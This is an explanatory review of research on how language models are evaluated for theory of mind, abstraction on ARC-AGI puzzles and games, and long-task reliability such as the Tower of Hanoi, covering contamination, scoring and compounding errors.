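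Hu and colleagues prefer the question about computation, which is more useful for predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. It is hard to answer, partly because psychologists don't agree on what people compute. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how beliefs lead to actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states. Better scores won't settle the question either, because of contamination, so researchers need to examine the computation more directly.

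### How one model keeps track of beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) did this mainly with Llama-3-70B, whose weights are public. The researchers wrote simple stories in which, for instance, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it, if he couldn't see her fill it.

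According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. At the word for each drink, it also stores the labels of the character and container that go with it. When a question names Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to retrieve the right drink's label, in effect "the second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

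Their evidence comes from an interchange intervention, in which they ran the model on two stories, copied some of the activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. The second story had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters, so that Carla came first and had tea. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When the researchers copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from a layer after the 56th, the answer to the first story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases they tried, so the copied activations evidently contained the word itself.

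Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories and was not the answer in the run that supplied the activations. The account predicts this error because at this stage the model has found only the label "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see how a loose association between Carla and coffee could produce the answer "beer".

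In another intervention, Prakash and colleagues used a story with a sentence saying that one character could not observe the other. They replaced the model's activations for that sentence with those from a story in which the character could observe the other. When they did this in layers 10 to 23, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

The behavioural studies could only show that models answered questions about some stories correctly and others incorrectly. These experiments show that a model got some of its right answers by using information about who did what and who saw it. They don't explain failures like those on Ullman's stories, because the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly. Another limitation is that the characters in the Bob and Carla stories are ignorant of a fact, whereas Sally is mistaken about one. However, Prakash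 and colleagues found that the model used the same mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism has much to do with minds, since a model would need similar labels to remember who owns which car. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated this question in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which Prakash and colleagues had also studied. They examined attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. One group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

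A belief is one kind of representation, and a photograph is another. If someone photographs a marble in a basket and Anne then moves the marble, the photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief. Sahin and colleagues found that the mechanism extended to such "false photographs", and even to tasks without natural language. The model therefore solved false-belief stories at least partly with machinery that isn't specific to beliefs, although it may have belief-specific machinery as well. (Psychologists also use false photographs as a control with people, to separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about outdated information in general.)

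### Acting on what others believe

Someone who understands beliefs should be able to use that understanding, and several studies from 2026 test whether models can. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task, so that the model had to make Sally believe something by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Some goals were more complicated, such as making one person believe that another person believes something false. Six models each attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

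GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people. The setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, affected its success more than theirs. Both people and models succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. The human baseline is unusual in that people used a click-and-drag display and had to pass two simple tasks before they could take part.

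Slater and colleagues also rewrote each task as a story with questions, to compare how well models act with how well they answer. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by acting were about an eighth of its odds of answering the questions correctly. For GPT-5, they found no clear difference. A good score on the questions therefore doesn't reliably show that a model will succeed when it has to act.

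*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had people and language models play games in which they had to anticipate an opponent's choices. One of the games was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the usual names. The simplest of the three computer opponents did not reason about the player's beliefs, while the most sophisticated took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 won more than people did, and it did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse. But people had only three seconds for each move, and each person had to adapt to all three opponents in turn, whereas each run of GPT-5 faced only one.

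Sohail and colleagues then fitted formal models of strategy to the choices, which is a way to study a system's computation without access to its weights. In a game between an employee and an employer who may inspect the work, both people and GPT-5 were best fitted by a strategy that considers how one's own choices will change the opponent's expectations. Simulated players using this strategy switched between working and shirking about as often as people did, but less often than GPT-5 did. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies best fitted people and GPT-5. So GPT-5 seems to reason about its opponents, though probably not in quite the way people do.

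*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game designed to separate knowledge of others from knowledge of oneself. Characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room, and then one of them has to name what is in a container. Before that, the player can tell someone something or ask for information, losing half a point either way, or pass without losing any points. If a teammate left before someone swapped the contents, the player should tell them what the container now holds. Telling a teammate who saw the swap wastes half a point.

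Ackerman tested 28 models and 10 people. Without a reasoning trace, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew or believed. Adding irrelevant events didn't consistently lower the models' scores, but adding changes in what a character knew did, as you would expect if the models were tracking those changes. The 10 people came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

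In one condition the model was in Sally's position. It had left the room while others were still inside, and it would have to name the contents of a container, which someone might have changed since. The right move was to ask a teammate. People did this about as well as they judged what others knew. Without a reasoning trace, no model did notably better than chance, even those that could tell when a teammate's information was out of date. Several recent models did as well as people when they could write a reasoning trace first.

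## ARC puzzles and games as tests of abstraction and learning

A model that has practised on thousands of scrambled alphabets may do well on a new one without being good at learning anything else. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it needed.

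Suppose two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten rounds and the other after five hundred. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, unless that person had already spent years playing something similar. A Go program can beat every human player, but it learns only Go and has to practise on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

Comparing people and machines on this definition requires keeping their prior knowledge and practice roughly equal. Chollet tried to do this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, numbers and space that people are thought to have from early in life. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it, so neither memorized answers nor statistics over many examples should help.

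In each example, one coloured grid turns into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Here is a tiny made-up puzzle, with ARC's number codes for the colours in brackets.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green, green, grey, cyan, cyan (3 3 5 8 8) | grey (5) |
| Example 2 | blue, yellow, orange (1 4 7) | yellow (4) |
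| Test | red, magenta, brown (2 6 9) | ? |

The natural answer is magenta, the colour in the middle. People usually see the colours, while language models are usually given numbers, which the designers intended as arbitrary labels for them.

### From 0% to 91%

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Programs built for the test did better, and the best entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several steps and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition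 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

That is well above the average person's score. ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-2 100% solvable by humans because at least two people solved each puzzle. But about nine or ten people tried each one, and on average fewer than five succeeded. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from this that the average human score is at most 53%.

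The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) itself suspects, in *ARC-AGI-3*, that some of this skill comes from AI companies training their models on similar puzzles. A company can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the hidden test puzzles may require little new learning. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think provides some evidence of training on ARC material. Its prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet its reasoning trace referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, although this doesn't show how much the material helped.

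Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. Despite this score, the small model does not have broad intelligence.

### Numbers, pictures and 480 puzzles

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designer had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by asking three models to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. The tests used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles that Mitchell's group had built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

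The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Each received the puzzles as text and as images, with and without the ability to run Python code. The human scores came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editor. Everyone had one attempt at each puzzle.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
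|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

When o3 read numbers and people saw pictures, o3 did slightly better, but it failed almost completely when it saw pictures too. Claude often formatted its grid differently from what the prompt asked, for instance with extra brackets, and accepting those answers raises its score on text from 60.2% to 72.5%.

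Much of the models' trouble with image puzzles came from misreading the images. They often got the grid's dimensions wrong, and Python helped o3 by letting it use image-processing software. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The accuracy of the output grids therefore understates how often these models found the intended rule.

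On text, accuracy overstates it. Without Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for only about 55%.

ARC puzzles also require the solver to write out the answer, which has little to do with abstraction. Given the puzzles as text and access to Python, o3 solved 80% of those about counting, compared with 61% for people, but only 46.7% of those about cleaning up a messy pattern, compared with 89% for people. Counting puzzles usually have small answers, while clean-up puzzles require the solver to reproduce a large grid with a few cells changed. Answer size can't fully explain the results, though, because clean-up was also one of the concepts for which the models most often relied on unintended rules.

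### A right grid from the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with them. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

The answer to one ConceptARC puzzle was the middle colour, as in the made-up puzzle above. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, put their codes in numerical order and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In Example 1, grey occurs once and the other colours twice, so the rule gives grey. In Example 2, each colour occurs once, and the second smallest of 1, 4 and 7 is 4, which is yellow. For the test row, the rule gives 6, or magenta, which is also correct. If you swap the first two cells of the test row, so that it reads 6 2 9, the middle colour becomes red, but Claude's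 rule still gives magenta.

Gemini offered nearly the same rule for the ConceptARC puzzle, while o3 took the middle element. o3 used shortcuts on other puzzles too. In one about above and below, it identified a stray colour by its higher code number, which happened to work in both examples. Claude found the bottom shape in a stack by checking which colour filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.

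When o3 got a text puzzle right without Python, it stated the intended rule 68.4% of the time, a valid but unintended rule 22.4% of the time, and a rule that did not fit the examples 9.2% of the time. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 72.7% of its correct answers, Gemini for 72.4% and Claude for 80.3%, compared with 91.1% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because it excludes the 18.8% of people's rules for correct answers that were missing or too unclear to judge. Across all 480 puzzles, o3 without Python gave both the right grid and the intended rule for 52.7%. People did so between 54% of the time, if none of the excluded rules matched the intended one, and 68%, if all of them did. People were therefore ahead of o3, but possibly by very little. The earlier study did not collect rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but made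 a mistake when drawing the grid.

The models' rules also varied from run to run. Each model attempted a sample of 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt and doesn't establish that the model has a settled understanding of the puzzle.

### Is an unintended rule a defect?

A handful of examples never determines a single rule, and Beger and colleagues avoid calling the unintended rules incorrect. In earlier work on letter-string puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell counted defensible alternative rules in people's favour. The text format also encourages numerical rules. Someone who saw only that 1 4 7 becomes 4 might well think of the middle value instead of the middle position. No one has tested how people do on ConceptARC when they see the puzzles as numbers.

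Still, ARC's designers wanted to test whether a solver thinks in terms of objects and simple relations, and a solver can use a rule about the order of colour codes without doing so. A solver that relies on such a rule is also likely to fail on grids that a person would consider the same puzzle. That seems the best reason to count the rule as a defect, and researchers can test for such failures by changing the colour codes.

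Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, after replacing the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as ! and &. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They infer that GPT-5.2 had become too closely fitted to the usual number format. That may be right, but rows of punctuation could also be harder for a language model to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. The experiment, which they call preliminary, did not control for this. A cleaner test would keep the digits but shuffle which colour each one stands for.

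All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rule matched the grid, and it did in over 90% of cases. For a correct grid, however, a match is weak evidence. Magenta fits both "take the middle colour" and "take the second smallest code", so the answer can't reveal which one Claude followed. (Experiments on how models add numbers have found that a model's account of its own method can be false.)

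Wrong grids are better evidence of whether a model used the rule it stated. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour code and remove the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. About half of o3's wrong grids on text came with a rule of this kind. Since its grids nearly always matched its rules, o3 apparently made these errors by following the rules, which is hard to explain if it made them up afterwards.

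Another approach is to test whether a model can use its rule in other tasks. In the *PotARCin* benchmark (2026), models must define an ARC rule formally, repair examples that break it and tell valid pairs of grids from corrupted ones. Someone who has grasped "take the middle colour" could do all of these things, but a model that has only found a way to the right grid may not be able to. The tester also doesn't have to trust the model's own account of the rule it used.

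### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games in which the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell each turn. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain how to win.

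The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize published 25 of them and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that a company could not prepare just by generating more games like the public ones. ARC Prize suspects this happened with the grid puzzles.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. This is partly meant to prevent brute force, since ARC Prize found that random search could solve some games in an early preview. It is also meant to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, because a player who learns quickly needs less experience of the game.

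ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people who played each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. The baseline *h* for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an AI system that takes *a* actions a level score of (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. The formula in the foundation's paper instead caps *h*/*a* at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32.

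Later levels count for more, because each level's number is also its weight. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 60 | did not finish | 0 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 7.51. The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 7.51/15, or 50.1%. A system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The overall score is the average of the scores for all games.

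Squaring makes the scores easy to misread, because a system can solve every level and still score low if it uses more actions than the baseline. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, while one that completes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck gets 40%.

### What 100% means for people

At launch, the foundation said that humans "can solve 100% of the environments", while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, while the AI figure is an efficiency score.

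The records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* give a better idea of how a typical person does. On the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

People who fail a level do not affect its human baseline, so a score of 100% is a good deal higher than an ordinary person would get. A forum commenter, momom2, accused the foundation of choosing its metric to guarantee high human scores. The accusation is partly justified but too harsh, because the foundation explained the baseline openly and had already relaxed it from the second-best player to the median one. Level and game scores are also capped, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people.

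### From below 1% to 100%

Scores have risen sharply since the launch in March 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Decoder also reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the end of July.

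OpenAI then found that ARC Prize's harness had been lowering its models' scores. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history became too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of discarding it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only a sixth as much text.

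ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features the model's developer offers to all customers. The table gives the hidden-game results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, followed by the December results that Faisal reports.

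| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human players did not forget their thoughts after every move. GPT-6 Astra's results also support this view. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, so it could evidently learn the games. Its much lower and more variable Standard scores must therefore largely reflect how well it could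 leave notes for itself, which is a useful skill but not the one ARC Prize set out to measure.

According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. But a harness designed around the games can contain its designers' ideas about how to solve them. The foundation's paper reports that in a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three other public games. In a different game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

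Systems built for the annual competition also combine a model with a lot of human design. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a freely available Chinese model without internet access. As it plays, it tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and writes files listing what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and which code it can reuse. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, with no training on the test games. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Frieder attributes the system's score to many complementary choices, so it can't be credited to the language model alone.

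### The resources that action counts leave out

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. A system can't finish hidden games in so few moves by acting at random, so this is strong evidence that Astra works out unfamiliar rules from very little experience. The notes it wrote in the Standard harness are consistent with this. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

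In separate runs with a harness that let it execute code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For the maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. The people at the test centre had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the results of those runs to the model and its tools together.

The scoring counts actions but ignores any thinking between moves, which was expensive for Astra. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, the 55 hidden games cost $17,332, or about $315 each. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Measured by money, people were still far more efficient in September 2026.

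The other omission matters more for Chollet's definition, which accounts for prior knowledge and practice. The count starts at the first move of a game, so it leaves out everything a model learned in training, which may include many similar games. ARC Prize made its games unlike one another and unlike existing video games, which limited the value of such practice, but it can't know what a company's training data contained. It also didn't match its human players on experience, and some of them had presumably played video games since childhood.

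## The Tower of Hanoi and failure as difficulty rises

ARC Prize made its tests harder by inventing new kinds of puzzle. Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, to see at what size a solver starts to fail. The Tower of Hanoi suits this well. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

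Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the middle peg, and then they have to move again to go on top of it. If moving the smaller disks takes *M* moves, the whole stack takes *M* + 1 + *M*. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 4,095 for twelve. For someone who knows the method, though, choosing the next move is hardly any harder with twelve disks than with three.

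### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* to argue that AI reasoning breaks down as problems grow. They tested reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

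The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a reasoning trace, and between DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, and DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that doesn't. Models attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A program checked every move, and a single wrong move meant failure.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning traces did as well as or better than the reasoning models and wrote much less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

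More surprisingly, the reasoning traces became shorter as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping also barely helped, even though following a method should be easier than discovering one. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

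### Which claims survive

The most embarrassing error by Apple's group was marking models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's revised paper leaves those puzzles out and relies on the smaller ones, since most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

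Even that failure may not apply to reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in Apple's three-pair puzzle. With a boat for four, it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

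Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need some 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. The revised paper stops at twelve disks. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and listing the moves for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model's stated reason may not be the real one, however, and stopping early would leave the list unfinished but wouldn't put a wrong move in it. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

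To test whether the length of the answer causes the failures, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time. Gemini still failed at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the only cause.

In the last experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reject this as a test of reasoning, comparing it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair reason not to credit the models with discovering the method, but it also weakens Apple's interpretation, because a model that can produce the method but makes a mistake in move 50 did not fail for lack of a plan.

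The models of early 2025 therefore did collapse on harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and supplying a method did not help them. There is also some evidence that their reasoning traces became shorter, since Gemini wrote less per request once the puzzles became too hard for it. These results do not establish a barrier to reasoning, because small mistakes in carrying out a known method could produce the same collapse.

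### One wrong move in a thousand

Suppose a solver knows the method and gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier results. The probability that it gets *m* moves right in a row is *pᵐ*. The table shows how often such a solver would complete the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
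| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that makes one mistake in a thousand moves completes the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks but 2% of the time with twelve, even though it is just as accurate on each move. Its success rate falls sharply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one mistake ruins the attempt. Improvement can look just as sudden, since cutting the error rate to one in ten thousand moves raises the twelve-disk success rate from 2% to 66%. Someone who saw only the final scores might take that for a new ability.

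Real models don't make errors at an exactly constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 97% accuracy, a constant error rate predicts 77% with eight disks, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. With ten disks, it got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with twelve it sometimes made its first mistake before move 50. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

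*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation for such steep falls. At each step, a model's attention heads have to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter. Raju and Netrapalli propose that slight inaccuracies in attention build up over many similar tokens until the model outputs a wrong token. These inaccuracies tend to reinforce each other instead of cancelling out, so as difficulty rises, accuracy stays near 100% at first and then drops quickly.

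Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. If *c* is the number of moves, a model with that score should solve about 55% of seven-disk puzzles and practically all five-disk ones. A constant error rate would give 43% and 81%.

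Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three models and eight tasks, with 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and told the model how to find which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, roughly matching the formula's predictions.

A good fit alone doesn't prove the explanation, since other processes could produce a similar curve. The multiplication experiment is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place and makes similar tokens easier to tell apart. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

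Apple's group had tested whether accumulated errors from random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The collapse still occurred, and in the Tower of Hanoi it came one disk earlier. This rules out unlucky random draws as the cause, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which can make a wrong token the most probable one.

### Checking each step

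To find out whether a model lacks a plan or makes mistakes in following one, researchers can supply the plan and score each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of common words with a number for each. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Suppose "tiger" is worth 20 and "cloud" is worth −5, and a model gives totals of 21 and then 16. The first step is wrong, but the second correctly subtracts 5 from the previous total. Step accuracy counts the second step as correct, but task accuracy doesn't, because it requires every step so far to be right.

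All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without a reasoning trace. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell, which compounding alone can't explain.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in accuracy by rewriting the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though very large models mostly overcame this. Adding mistakes lowered accuracy further, including in large models, apparently because the models continued the pattern of errors. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to write a reasoning trace.

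The researchers then measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a model's accuracy per step, *p*, is constant, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can mean that a model completes tasks ten times as long.

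Step scores also help separate failures that look alike in Apple's results. A mistake at move 100 of the Tower of Hanoi may well be a slip. But in the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, the first mistake came as early as move 4 of 11, which accumulated error is much less likely to explain.

Reliable execution is still a real ability that many jobs depend on. Writing out 1,023 moves is a reasonable test of it, but in a test of planning, the long list is an irrelevant task demand. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports sharp collapses in newer models on nine adjustable puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, though a model that can run code can easily get around the problem.

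### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Understanding the question, like writing a long answer, is an irrelevant demand, and it is often difficult for small models. Hu and Frank measured the effect of such demands by testing the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways.

One test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, the researchers gave the model both sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to say which was more grammatical. In the other version, they ran each sentence through the model without a question and multiplied together the probabilities it gave to the tokens. They counted the model as correct if the grammatical sentence came out more probable. This version doesn't require the model to know what "grammatically correct" means or remember which sentence was number 1.

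Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than asking the model directly, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. They found a similar gap between choosing the answer to a digit matrix and writing it. They also tested a model called OLMo at ten stages of its training, and the easier methods showed ability earlier. A researcher who used only the harder methods could conclude that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size, when larger models are only better at taking the test.

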